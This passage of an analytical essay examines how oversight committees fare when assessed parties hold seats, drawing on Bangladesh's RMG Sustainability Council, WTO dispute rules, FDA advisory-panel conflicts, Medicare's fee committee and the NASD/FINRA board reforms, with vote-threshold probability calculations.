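The owners' veto didn't stop inspections that were already under way. The RSC's board can't restrict the chief safety officer's work, and it can remove the officer only for cause. Since the board decides by consensus, the unions could in principle block an unjustified removal or attempts to weaken the programme's rules.

The board nevertheless loosened its procedure for punishing factories that don't make repairs. The procedure has three stages: a notice, a warning, and termination, after which the brands must stop buying from the factory. Factories at the second stage can now get extra time if they have cooperated or have fixed 90 percent of the problems found in their first inspection. Clean Clothes Campaign objects that almost all factories meet the 90 percent test, and that the remaining problems can include missing fire alarms.

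If the board followed its own articles, the union directors must have agreed to these changes or at least let them pass. They may have wanted something in return, or thought a deadlock would do more harm. Some may have considered the changes reasonable. A veto protects a group only when its members are willing to use it, and a union that needs the owners' agreement for its next proposal has a reason to hold back.

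Terminations fell after that:

| Year | Factories moved to a warning | Factories terminated |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 24 |
| 2022 | 99 | 17 |
| 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| 2024, to October | 18 | 5 |

These figures could mean that the owners weakened enforcement, or that the programme had already dealt with its worst factories. If nearly every factory has made 90 percent of its original repairs, fewer should need punishing. The counts also start after the handover, so they can't be used to compare how many factories the RSC and the Accord terminated. Two of the organisations behind the memo are observers on the International Accord's steering committee, and all three want the owners removed from control of daily operations.

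The evidence about what happened to terminated factories is stronger. The owners' associations had agreed to withdraw these factories' customs permits within four weeks. Without a permit, a factory can't import materials duty-free, which usually makes exporting too expensive. Clean Clothes Campaign found that withdrawals took more than 13 months on average in the period with complete data. Of 57 factories terminated by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least 13 were supplying brands that had signed the Accord.

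The agreement had a default for this problem. If the associations missed the four-week deadline, the brands had to stop buying from every factory with the same owner. This would have been expensive for owners and should have given the associations a strong reason to act on time. But the RSC never applied the default. A default outcome has little force if it takes effect only when a committee that includes the assessed party decides to use it.

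Boiler safety shows how a slow or deadlocked committee can delay a new requirement. The Accord's committee decided in June 2019 to add boilers to its inspections, but factories refused to cooperate, and the brands worried about antagonising the owners' main association. The delay therefore began before the owners had any votes. The RSC started its own boiler programme in December 2020. Four years later, it hadn't completed the required inspections at 1,211 of its 1,476 factories, or 82 percent.

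In April 2024 the RSC reported that a sixth of the boilers it had inspected had immediate safety problems. In January 2025 a boiler that the RSC had never reported inspecting exploded at a factory in the programme, injuring at least 30 people. An inspection might not have prevented the explosion, and a shortage of engineers probably explains part of the delay, since the board eventually agreed to hire 27 more after repeated requests from the unions and the observers. But every month without an agreement left boilers uninspected, so owners who wanted to avoid inspections could do so without winning a vote.

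A consensus rule can also leave people unsure whether they have made a decision. In November 2025 the RSC announced that it would begin monitoring wages, contracts, child labour and freedom of association (Mirdha, *RMG Sustainability Council expands mandate beyond safety*). The RSC's managing director told The Financial Express that the board had agreed to this on October 20 (*RSC to expand activities beyond safety issues amid industry disagreement*). The president of the knitwear exporters' association, which has seats on the board, disputed that the board had agreed.

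The other owners' association told its members not to respond to the RSC's letter until the next board meeting, according to The Daily Star's *RMG Sustainability Council Bangladesh*. A recorded vote would have made it harder to dispute what the board had decided, but it wouldn't have forced the factories to cooperate. An assessed party that controls access to its own buildings can often obstruct a decision it failed to veto.

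### Reversing the default in trade disputes

The clearest example of a reversed default comes from international trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel of experts heard disputes between governments and wrote a report. The report became binding only if the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the losing government, as a member, could veto the ruling against it.

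The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995, kept the consensus rule but required consensus to reject a panel's report instead of to adopt it. Under Article 16.4 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding, the members adopt a report within 60 days unless they agree by consensus not to, or one of the parties appeals. The losing government can now block a ruling only if every other member agrees, including the government that won.

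Governments challenged the European Community's rules on banana imports under both systems. The Community blocked two GATT panel reports against the rules in the early 1990s. Several governments brought a new case under the WTO, which adopted the rulings against the Community in 1997. Changing the default made the rulings binding, but the Community didn't reach a settlement with the Latin American exporters until 2009.

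Counting blocked reports would understate how much the GATT veto mattered. A government that expected its opponent to block a ruling could accept a poor settlement or decide not to complain at all. Losing governments also let many reports through, perhaps because they wanted others to do the same when they won.

Reversing the default, so that a change passes unless every member rejects it, would be dangerous for a committee that writes its own rules. If nine members each independently have a 0.7 chance of opposing a needless change, it will pass 96 percent of the time. The WTO can use this rule because an independent panel has already examined the case. The members' vote is then close to a formality, and whoever writes the report has the power to decide.

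The WTO also left each government a veto over appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from losing governments. Its members are appointed by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The United States argued that the body had exceeded its authority and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear appeals. Losing governments could then block rulings again, because appealing to a body that could not hear the case kept the panel's report from being adopted.

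A milder reform is "consensus minus one", under which everyone except the assessed party must agree. This removes the most obvious veto, but every other member keeps one. On a committee of nine, if each of the eight members besides the assessed operator has an independent 0.7 chance of supporting a necessary finding, all eight will support it only 6 percent of the time. Two of those eight are also operators, and they may go easy on a competitor because they expect the committee to assess them next.

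## Recusal, disclosure and the votes of conflicted members

"Consensus minus one" is a narrow form of recusal that excludes only the assessed party. Other committees ask anyone with a financial interest in the result to withdraw. Whether these withdrawals make a needed safety change more likely depends on how the committee then counts votes and how much the remaining members relied on the knowledge of those who withdrew.

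### What a conflicted member may still do

A member who discloses an interest still votes as usual. Disclosure affects the result only if her colleagues discount what she says or she becomes more careful. A member who abstains gives up her vote but can still argue. If she leaves the room, she also gives up the chance to argue, and the others can speak freely about her employer. Exclusion from membership goes furthest, because someone who never joins also can't shape the agenda or lobby members between meetings.

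The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold, often asks advisory committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) describes how the FDA handled members' conflicts of interest in the early 2000s. Members listed their interests on a form, and an official read out the relevant ones at the start of the meeting. The FDA occasionally barred a member from voting, or from attending at all.

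Recusal can also cover only part of a decision. The vice-chair of the committee that wrote the *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* had ties to four companies and didn't vote on six of the guideline's sections. Partial recusal works for a long document with separable parts, but not for a single question such as whether to shut a plant.

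A committee that wants an expert's knowledge but not her vote can let her speak and then abstain. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports a survey in which panel members overwhelmingly favoured this for experts with conflicts. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote* reports that the FDA drafted a rule barring panel members with financial conflicts from voting, but removed it from the final policy.

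### The nine-seat committee after recusal

Suppose the three operators on the nine-seat committee recuse themselves from a vote on a needed change, which each of the six independent members has a 0.7 chance of supporting. If the rules still require five votes, the chance of adoption stays at 42 percent, because an operator who withdraws has the same effect as one who votes "no". If a majority of the remaining six is enough, the change needs four votes, and its chance of adoption is:

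15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ = 0.74

The benefit therefore comes entirely from lowering the number of votes required. The same is true at higher thresholds:

| Original threshold | Operators vote "no", or withdraw with the threshold unchanged | Operators withdraw and the threshold shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 42% | 74% (four of six) |
| Six of nine | 12% | 74% (four of six) |
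| Seven of nine | 0% | 42% (five of six) |

If each independent member has a 30 percent chance of supporting a needless change, lowering the threshold from five votes to four raises the chance of adopting it from 1 to 7 percent.

Recusing only the company under review, while its two competitors keep voting, may achieve nothing. If one of the three operators withdraws, eight members remain and a majority is still five, so the needed change still passes 42 percent of the time. If a second withdraws, a majority of the remaining seven is four, and the chance rises to 74 percent. The third operator's withdrawal does not raise it further.

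If qualified independent members are available to fill the empty seats, the committee would again adopt 90 percent of needed changes, but it would also adopt slightly more unnecessary ones.

These figures assume that the independent members judge just as well without the operators. Suppose instead that excluding the operators leaves the six independent members so unsure about the engineering that each supports a needed change with probability 0.5. At least four of the six then support it only 34 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when the operators are present and vote against it. The loss of knowledge has to be severe, pushing each member's probability below about 0.54, before exclusion blocks more needed changes than letting three permanent opponents vote.

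Needless changes may become more common too. If losing the operators' advice raises each member's chance of supporting a needless change from 0.3 to 0.4, the committee adopts 18 percent of such changes instead of 7 percent.

Keeping the operators in the room without votes would avoid these losses if they gave honest advice. But if they used the discussion to argue against a needed change, and this lowered each independent member's support from 0.7 to 0.6, the change's chance of adoption would fall from 74 to 54 percent. That is still better than letting them vote, so abstention looks like a reasonable default unless the operators are unusually persuasive or the other members are reluctant to criticise them to their faces.

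### How often members step aside

Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Committee members and voting consultants had a conflict in 28 percent of their appearances, but the FDA recused members only about 1 percent of the time.

New guidance in January 2002 required more detailed disclosure at meetings about specific products. Afterwards, at least 94 percent of disclosures at these meetings gave the type of conflict, its value and whether it involved the drug's sponsor or a competitor. The guidance had little effect on how often members had conflicts or recused themselves. It didn't require members to name the competitor, and the share of disclosures that did so fell from 54 percent to 1 percent.

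The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published more recent figures. Its *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. Of 496 invitations to members, 15 ended in recusal. The FDA let one member with a financial conflict take part under a waiver, and seven times it let a member take part despite a relationship that might have made the member look partial.

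Under federal law, an agency can grant a committee member a conflict-of-interest waiver if the member's financial interest is too small to affect their work, or if the need for the member outweighs the conflict. One member who received a waiver owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA considered the member's expertise necessary and noted that the stock made up less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate.

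Outsiders can't easily check whether the FDA applies these tests consistently. In 2019 it withdrew a published ten-step method for deciding who had a conflict and who could take part anyway. By March 2026 the agency hadn't replaced that method, more than 13 years after a law required guidance on the subject.

Recusal rules also leave out some people who represent an interest. The two opioid committees may each include a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict rules because the job is to represent industry. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove such members wherever the law allowed. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations* that the FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies.

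### Whether ties predict votes

To test whether conflicts affected votes, Lurie and colleagues chose one yes-or-no question from each of 76 drug-specific meetings. Panels with a higher share of conflicted members were no more likely to favour the drug. The researchers then compared members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample, covering 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members tied only to the sponsor from those tied to both the sponsor and its competitors.

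One of the two studies reports a relative risk and the other an odds ratio. A relative risk of 1.10 means that conflicted members were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug, so if 60 percent of the other members voted for it, 66 percent of the conflicted members would too. An odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of voting for the drug, where the odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". The last column of this table converts both results to the same scale.

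| Study and type of tie | Reported effect | Chance of voting for the drug, if members without ties have a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues: sponsor | Relative risk 0.74 (95% interval 0.39 to 1.39) | 44% |
| Lurie and colleagues: competitor | Relative risk 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 72% |
| Lurie and colleagues: any | Relative risk 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 66% |
| Pham-Kanter: sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
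| Pham-Kanter: sponsor and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| Pham-Kanter: advisory boards for the sponsor only | Odds ratio 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

The first row is nearly useless, because only 11 meetings had votes that could be analysed for ties to the sponsor. The competitor result is stranger, because one would expect someone paid by a rival to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with any industry tie might generally favour drug companies. If so, a rule that covers only ties to the company under review would miss part of the problem.

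Pham-Kanter found that working for several competing companies had no clear effect on votes, while sitting on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had a large one. A drug company probably invites people who already think well of its product, so the board seat may not be what creates their favorable opinion. If so, the tie would still help predict members' votes, but making them give up their fees might not change those votes. Relias Media quotes her warning that simply counting ties would lose some good along with the bad.

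Genevieve Kanter, who previously published as Pham-Kanter, later put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. This is close to the nine-point difference in the table.

By contrast, Golec and Cooper (2015), in a report also called *FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed over 5,700 votes on 416 drug evaluations and found almost no evidence that conflicts affected the votes. They also found that when the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts were about 40 percent less likely than other members to have disagreed with the decision.

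Golec and Cooper take this as a sign that conflicted members may judge better. It is weak evidence, because a member who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval. The FDA also already knows how the panel voted when it makes its decision, so that decision isn't an independent test of who was right. Golec and Cooper's institute accepts corporate donations and had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers. Lurie and his colleagues had a position too, since they worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

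*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial conflicts were associated with their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for speakers at the meetings' public sessions, where those with financial conflicts were more likely to testify in favour of the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Because these speakers don't vote, recusal would not reduce any influence they have.

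### Whether the result would have changed

Lurie and colleagues also recounted each vote without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four. This shift toward less favourable margins would happen even without bias. If a panel votes 12 to 0 for a drug and the recount drops three conflicted members, the margin falls from 12 to 9 even though those three voted like everyone else.

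The recount didn't reverse a single recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the agency's supporters saw this as proof that its policies worked. Lurie replied that nobody would accept any conflict of interest on a jury just because the verdict stayed the same. Both sides drew strong conclusions from only 43 meetings. If those meetings were a random sample, finding no reversals would still be compatible with a true reversal rate of about 7 percent.

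Bias can affect individual votes without changing most results. Suppose a panel of nine decides by majority and each member has a 0.6 chance of voting for a drug. The panel favours the drug 73 percent of the time. If one member has a tie only to the sponsor, and a 0.69 chance of voting for the drug, this rises to 75 percent. With three such members it rises to 79 percent, and with three members of the sponsor's advisory boards, each with a 0.88 chance, it rises to 90 percent. So a committee can probably tolerate one modest conflict, but several strong ones can change results fairly often.

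Two disputed votes about drugs already on the market show how conflicted members can affect the outcome when the other members are closely divided. In 2005 a panel considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. The researchers didn't include this meeting in their recount because it took place after the study period and the FDA didn't classify it as a meeting about a specific product.

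The other vote concerned the contraceptive pills Yaz and Yasmin. *Red Tape Tightrope* (2014) describes a panel that voted 15 to 11 to keep them on sale. All four panel members with ties to Bayer, the pills' manufacturer, voted with the majority. Without those four, the vote would have been 11 to 11. A tie might well have left the pills on sale, since the FDA would have had no recommendation to withdraw them.

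These cases became well known because the votes were close and the members' ties to companies were embarrassing, so they can't show how often conflicts change a result. But they resemble a vote on a safety change more than most votes in the larger studies do. A member who favours the company votes for action when a panel considers a new drug, but votes to leave things as they are when it considers withdrawing a drug or adding a requirement. In the second situation, a high threshold or a tied vote may work in that member's favour.

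The stakes also differ, because a professor who earns consulting fees from a drug company usually has another job, whereas an operator's employee may be voting on a cost to the company that pays her salary. An effect of 10 percentage points on drug panels could therefore greatly underestimate the bias on a committee of operators. However, a drug panel only gives advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA agreed with its advisers in most cases, and that when they disagreed, it was usually the FDA that favoured approval. Members who expect someone else to decide may vote differently from members whose vote binds a company.

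### The cost of excluding experts

Recusal may reduce bias, but it can also remove an expert the committee needs. Lurie and colleagues mention an FDA panel that discussed whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant to panel members with conflicts. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the average expertise of panel members fell sharply afterwards and that members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what the law's supporters wanted. Expertise and other personal characteristics predicted votes better than financial ties did. Conflicted members had a weak tendency to favour approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the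 reverse was true under a broader definition.

The finding supports the worry about lost knowledge, but the timing makes it harder to interpret. In mid-2007 the FDA also switched from having members vote aloud in turn to having them vote simultaneously. A member who no longer hears an expert's objection before voting may be more likely to approve a drug, whether or not the panel has fewer experts. More approval votes also don't necessarily mean more mistakes. Congress removed the limit on waivers in 2012.

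How much expertise a committee loses by excluding conflicted members depends partly on how hard it looks for replacements. In 2008, GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* found that the FDA and industry wanted the same leading experts, but that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth and might have found more candidates by searching more widely. In Lurie's study, the share of appearances involving a conflict ranged from 10 percent on the reproductive health committee to 51 percent on the anaesthetics committee, and was at or below 20 percent on seven of the 16 committees. Some fields seem able to do without most conflicted experts, though others may be too small or too close to industry to do so.

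### Bias and information in Medicare's fee committee

The drug studies measure bias much better than they measure knowledge, but a study of doctors' fees tried to measure both. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, relies on a committee convened by the American Medical Association to judge how much work each medical procedure involves. Specialist societies propose values, which need two thirds of the committee's votes to pass. Most members represent specialties themselves. Medicare accepts about 90 percent of the committee's recommendations.

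Chan and Dickstein (2018), in *Industry Input in Policymaking*, examined 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013. They wanted to know whether a proposal did better when the committee's members had interests similar to those of the specialists behind it. Two specialties that perform the same mix of procedures gain and lose from the same changes in fees, so the study measured how similar their work was. If σᵢₛ is the share of specialty s's work that consists of procedure i, the affiliation between specialties s and t is:

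a(s, t) = −√Σᵢ(σᵢₛ − σᵢₜ)²

Identical specialties have an affiliation score of zero, and the score becomes more negative as their work differs. For example, if one specialty divides its work equally between office visits and minor surgery, and another does 50 percent office visits, 30 percent minor surgery and 20 percent scans, their affiliation is −0.28. A third specialty that does only scans has an affiliation of −1.22 with the first. For each proposal, Chan and Dickstein scored every committee member against the most similar of the specialties making the proposal, then averaged the scores.

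The study compared proposals at the same meeting and controlled for which specialties performed each procedure, because specialties close to the committee might also perform more difficult procedures. The remaining differences came mostly from which of the eligible specialties had joined the proposal, and weren't related to the price predicted from the procedure's other characteristics.

An increase of one standard deviation in affiliation raised the recommended value by 10 percent, and the published version, *Industry Input in Policy Making* (2019), reports the same figure. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of affiliation raised the value by 17 percent. This is a large effect, given that affiliation should have no bearing on how much work a procedure takes.

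An ordinary recusal rule would miss many indirect conflicts of interest. Hand surgeons may never operate on a spine, so they have no direct stake in the fee for spinal surgery. But they share many other procedures with the orthopaedic surgeons who might propose that fee, which gives them a reason to support their colleagues. If only the orthopaedic surgeons were recused, the hand surgeons could still vote.

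Changing how many seats each specialty has would also have little effect. Chan and Dickstein estimated that giving every proposal the same affiliation would move 1.9 percent of revenue between specialties, or about $1.3 billion a year in Medicare spending. Allocating seats by the number of doctors in each specialty would move only about a fifth as much money between procedures as equal affiliation would. Internal medicine would have four seats instead of an average of 1.5, but its revenue would rise by less than 1 percent, partly because many other specialties already share its interest in office visit fees.

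Affiliation had a mixed effect on the information the committee received. Specialties support their proposals with surveys of doctors, and they surveyed 33 percent fewer doctors when their affiliation with the committee was one standard deviation higher, apparently because a friendly committee demanded less proof. But some useful information is hard to prove, such as how difficult one operation is compared with another, and Chan and Dickstein argue that specialists communicate it more credibly to people who share their interests.

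Private insurers are free to ignore Medicare's prices, so their responses provide a test of this idea. A 10 percent rise in a Medicare price was associated with a rise of about 9 percent in private prices when the change came from the committee, and about 4 percent when it did not. Insurers followed changes from high-affiliation proposals slightly more closely than those from low-affiliation ones, although they seemed to mark down the committee's prices somewhat. This suggests that insurers found useful information in the recommendations, but the extra benefit from affiliation was small and much less certain than its effect on prices.

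The result on surveys may be the most useful one for a safety committee. Operators might bring less test data to sympathetic members, while a sceptical committee could make them prove their claims, but sympathetic members might learn more about risks that no test measures. A committee could try to get both the data and the knowledge of untested risks by letting operators discuss a proposal with engineers who understand their work, then leaving the vote to people who have no stake and can insist on evidence.

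### Limits set outside the committee

Recusal becomes impractical when most members have an interest. US fishery councils let members with fishing interests vote on catches, and those members have to stand aside only if they meet a narrow test. A wider test could leave a council without many of the people who know the boats and the fishing grounds. An alternative is to let everyone vote, but only on options below a limit set by scientists.

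Suppose a council of nine is choosing how much fish its boats may catch in a year. Five members fish for a living and want 140 tonnes, while the other four want 80. By majority vote, the council chooses 140. If the five recuse themselves, it chooses 80, and no one who fishes takes part in the decision. If scientists estimate that the stock can sustain 100 tonnes and the council may not exceed their estimate, the five members can get no more than 100. They can still use their knowledge to help decide when the season opens and how to share the catch.

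Capping what a committee can approve at a scientific estimate of the safe level limits the damage a biased majority can do, but only if the estimate is sound. If scientists estimate that a fish stock can sustain a catch of 100 tonnes when it can sustain only 90, the cap still permits overfishing. Members who can no longer vote for 140 tonnes also have a reason to press the scientists for a higher estimate. The method works only for risks that can be expressed as a number, so it suits tonnes of fish or parts per million of a pollutant better than a judgement about whether a factory's managers take warnings seriously.

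Overfishing could fall after such a limit took effect because fuel became more expensive, boats left the fishery, or the fish had several good breeding years. A better test than a before-and-after comparison would be to compare stocks where the scientists' limit forced the council to reduce the catch with similar stocks where the council had already chosen a catch below the limit.

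## Control through money, appointments and agendas

Recusal rules apply only to sitting members. An assessed party can still get the result it wants by helping to choose the members, paying for the staff or controlling which cases reach the committee. This influence is harder to detect than a bloc of operators voting "no" because it doesn't appear in the vote count.

### Choosing the independent members

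Audit committees have some of the strictest independence rules of any oversight committee. A company's managers prepare its accounts, an outside auditor checks them, and the audit committee, made up of company directors, supervises the auditor. Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 301, every member of a listed company's audit committee must be independent. Members may collect their directors' fees, but they can't accept consulting, advisory or other payments from the company, and they can't be affiliated with it or its subsidiaries.

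The same section makes the committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate. Managers therefore can't weaken the committee by cutting its budget, even though all the money comes from the company they run.

The Act contains much less about how directors are chosen. Stock exchange rules generally leave nominations to independent directors, but a chief executive can still suggest names and meet the candidates. A friend of the chief executive who has never taken a consulting fee from the company could easily pass the Act's test. It makes sense to consult the chief executive because she knows which skills the board lacks and may share more with directors she trusts, but she also has a reason to prefer people who won't ask difficult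 questions.

Suppose half the qualified candidates for a safety committee are sceptical of operators and have a 0.9 chance of supporting a necessary change, while the other half are deferential and have a 0.5 chance. Members picked at random would have a 0.7 chance on average, the figure used earlier for the nine-seat committee. If an operator could make sure that only deferential candidates were chosen, the chance of adoption at a threshold of five votes would fall sharply:

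| Committee | Independent members picked at random | Only deferential candidates picked |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent members | 90% | 50% |
| Six independent members, three operators always opposed | 42% | 11% |

An operator that picks all nine members but has no seat does almost as much damage as three operators that always vote "no". The members it picks would all pass an independence test, and they don't need to know why the operator chose them.

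The calculation assumes that the operator can tell the two kinds of candidate apart, which is often difficult. People may also become tougher once appointed, especially if the operator has no say over whether they keep their seats. A single long term therefore protects a member better than several short ones, but it also keeps a bad appointee in place longer.

### Deciding which cases go forward

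A committee can act only on the proposals brought to it. If nine independent members would adopt 90 percent of necessary changes but the staff bring them only half, the committee adopts 45 percent. Its voting record would still look excellent, because it would show approval of 90 percent of the necessary changes put to a vote.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had a filter of this kind. It regulated American brokerage firms, which were its members, and also ran the Nasdaq stock market. Its most powerful members were market makers, firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell a stock and earn the difference, called the spread. In August 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1996) censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules and federal law, and attributed this partly to the market makers' undue influence. The NASD settled without admitting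 or denying the findings about its conduct.

NASD staff investigated suspected violations but needed permission from a district committee of industry members to bring a case. In a longer report released with the order, the SEC compared this role to a grand jury's and noted that it let the industry veto cases the staff wanted to bring. The district committees also judged contested cases and approved settlements. Market makers held a majority on the committees central to the disciplinary process, while investors and other brokers had much less representation.

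By 1990 the NASD had information suggesting that market makers were keeping spreads wide. Dealers quoted many stocks almost entirely in even eighths of a dollar, so the spread was rarely narrower than 25 cents. Some market makers also retaliated against competitors who offered better prices. In 1993 *Forbes* reported that they phoned firms to complain when those firms narrowed their spreads. A senior NASD executive told colleagues he believed the report, but the NASD still didn't investigate properly.

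The NASD was much keener to pursue small firms that the market makers disliked. These firms traded heavily through an electronic system for small orders, which could leave market makers with losses when their quotes were out of date. The NASD's directory listed a dedicated phone number for violations of that system's rules, and some firms underwent special inspections. In 1994 the firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers had refused to trade at their quoted prices. An NASD committee excluded most of them using criteria that conflicted with the rules.

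The SEC counted the NASD's formal disciplinary cases against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms:

| Year | Refusing to trade at a quoted price | Trade reporting violations | Excessive spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 | 44 |

The numbers in the first two columns may be low because the staff proposed few good cases, rather than because the industry committees blocked them. The staff may have expected a refusal, or their procedures may have been poor. The NASD investigated broken quotes only after someone filed a written complaint, and even a successful complainant didn't get the trade. Three firms filed most of the 1994 complaints, and the SEC took no position on whether those firms had broken rules themselves.

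The NASD brought more cases over broken quotes and trade reporting in 1995, before it changed its board. The SEC attributed the increase to the NASD having learned of the SEC's concerns. Pressure from an outside regulator can therefore change a committee's priorities without changing its membership, though the effect may fade when the regulator turns to other matters.

Market makers influenced new rules at an early stage too. Ideas for limiting the small-order system often came from trade associations they controlled, or from members of the NASD's Trading Committee, most of whom were market makers. The drafters gave little thought to other brokers or investors before a proposal reached a vote. Incumbents who control admissions can also keep out future opponents as well as competitors. In New York, committees made up largely of people from market-making firms reviewed applications to join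 the NASD, delayed applicants who seemed likely to use the system heavily, and encouraged restrictions on what many could do once admitted.

The NASD also tried to control the evidence. Before paying an outside economist to study a question, it sometimes did preliminary research to find out the likely answer. One contract let it block publication by paying $1,000 because, according to an internal memo, poor results might bring bad publicity. Outside testers of AI models can face a similar problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading developers largely control what the public learns from an evaluation.

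### The safeguards of 1996

The settlement required 14 changes. Public and other non-industry members had to hold at least half the seats on the NASD's board, its regulatory subsidiaries' boards and several important committees, including the one that nominated board members. An audit committee with a public chair and a non-industry majority would supervise a substantial internal audit staff. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement, and in return the SEC didn't fine it.

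The most direct remedy was to remove the industry's veto. The staff gained sole discretion over which matters to investigate and prosecute, subject only to supervision by the boards. District committees could no longer review membership applications or decide whether to bring cases. Changing who sat on those committees would have been weaker, because even a balanced committee could have blocked cases the staff considered sound.

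Non-industry members with half the seats on a 12-member board that decides by majority can stop the industry from weakening a rule, but they need at least one industry vote to adopt a stricter one. The NASD had already gone further than the order required. After a review led by former Senator Warren Rudman, it reorganised in early 1996 and gave non-industry members a majority of the board.

That majority did not have to be fully independent. The plan that the SEC (1996) published in July called for nine to 13 governors, with a non-industry majority that included at least two "public" governors. The Federal Register (1996) defined a public governor as a non-industry person with no material business relationship with a broker, a dealer or the NASD. On a board of nine with five non-industry governors, as many as three of the five could therefore have had such a relationship. The SEC's chairman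 nonetheless said in August that the board now had a majority of public directors.

The NASD adopted so many reforms at about the same time that it is hard to tell how much each one achieved. Better enforcement after 1996 could have come from new board members, independent prosecutors, more money or closer attention from the SEC. Anyone who wants to keep one safeguard and drop another therefore has to argue from how each works rather than from the overall result.

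### The proposal to restore an industry majority

The NASD's successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), now wants to drop the public-majority rule. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA filed a proposal on November 2, 2026, to give industry representatives more board seats than public representatives. The SEC published notice of the proposal on November 10.

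Brokerage firms elect seven of FINRA's ten industry governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Small firms, with up to 150 registered employees, elect three. Large firms, with 500 or more, elect three, and mid-size firms elect one. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Public governors hold 12 seats and the chief executive holds one, according to a FINRA press release.

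Under the proposal, the board would have between 13 and 20 members, including the chief executive, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. If every governor votes and a majority decides, the balance would change as follows:

| Board | Public | Industry | Chief executive | Votes for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 12 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Smallest proposed | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
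| Largest proposed | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The public governors can currently win any vote if they all agree. On the smallest proposed board, the industry governors could do the same. On the largest, they would be one vote short and would need the vote of the chief executive or a public governor. Industry governors would have a majority on a board with an odd number of seats and exactly half the seats on a board with an even number, so adding or removing one seat could decide whether they needed anyone else's support.

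FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient, help it draw on industry expertise and broaden participation by different kinds of firms. But the industry would have at most ten seats at any permitted board size, the same number it has now, so its majority would come entirely from cutting public seats. FINRA could include a wider range of firms by dividing the industry seats differently, without cutting any public seats.

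Its stronger argument is that the conditions of 1996 no longer exist. The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer runs a market on which its most powerful members make money. Professional staff control enforcement decisions, and FINRA members take no part in its independent adjudication. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. If the industry's veto over individual cases caused most of the harm, the safeguard that removed that veto would remain.

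But brokerage firms still have an interest in lighter rules and cheaper inspections. The 1996 order kept the staff's discretion under the board's supervision, so a change in who controls the board could still affect enforcement, for example through the budget or the choice of senior managers. The proposal would also allow industry majorities on the committees for finance, nominations and regulatory policy. If FINRA otherwise kept its present method of appointment, industry governors could choose the public governors. They could prefer deferential candidates, as in the nine-seat example, and still fill every public seat with someone who met the definition.

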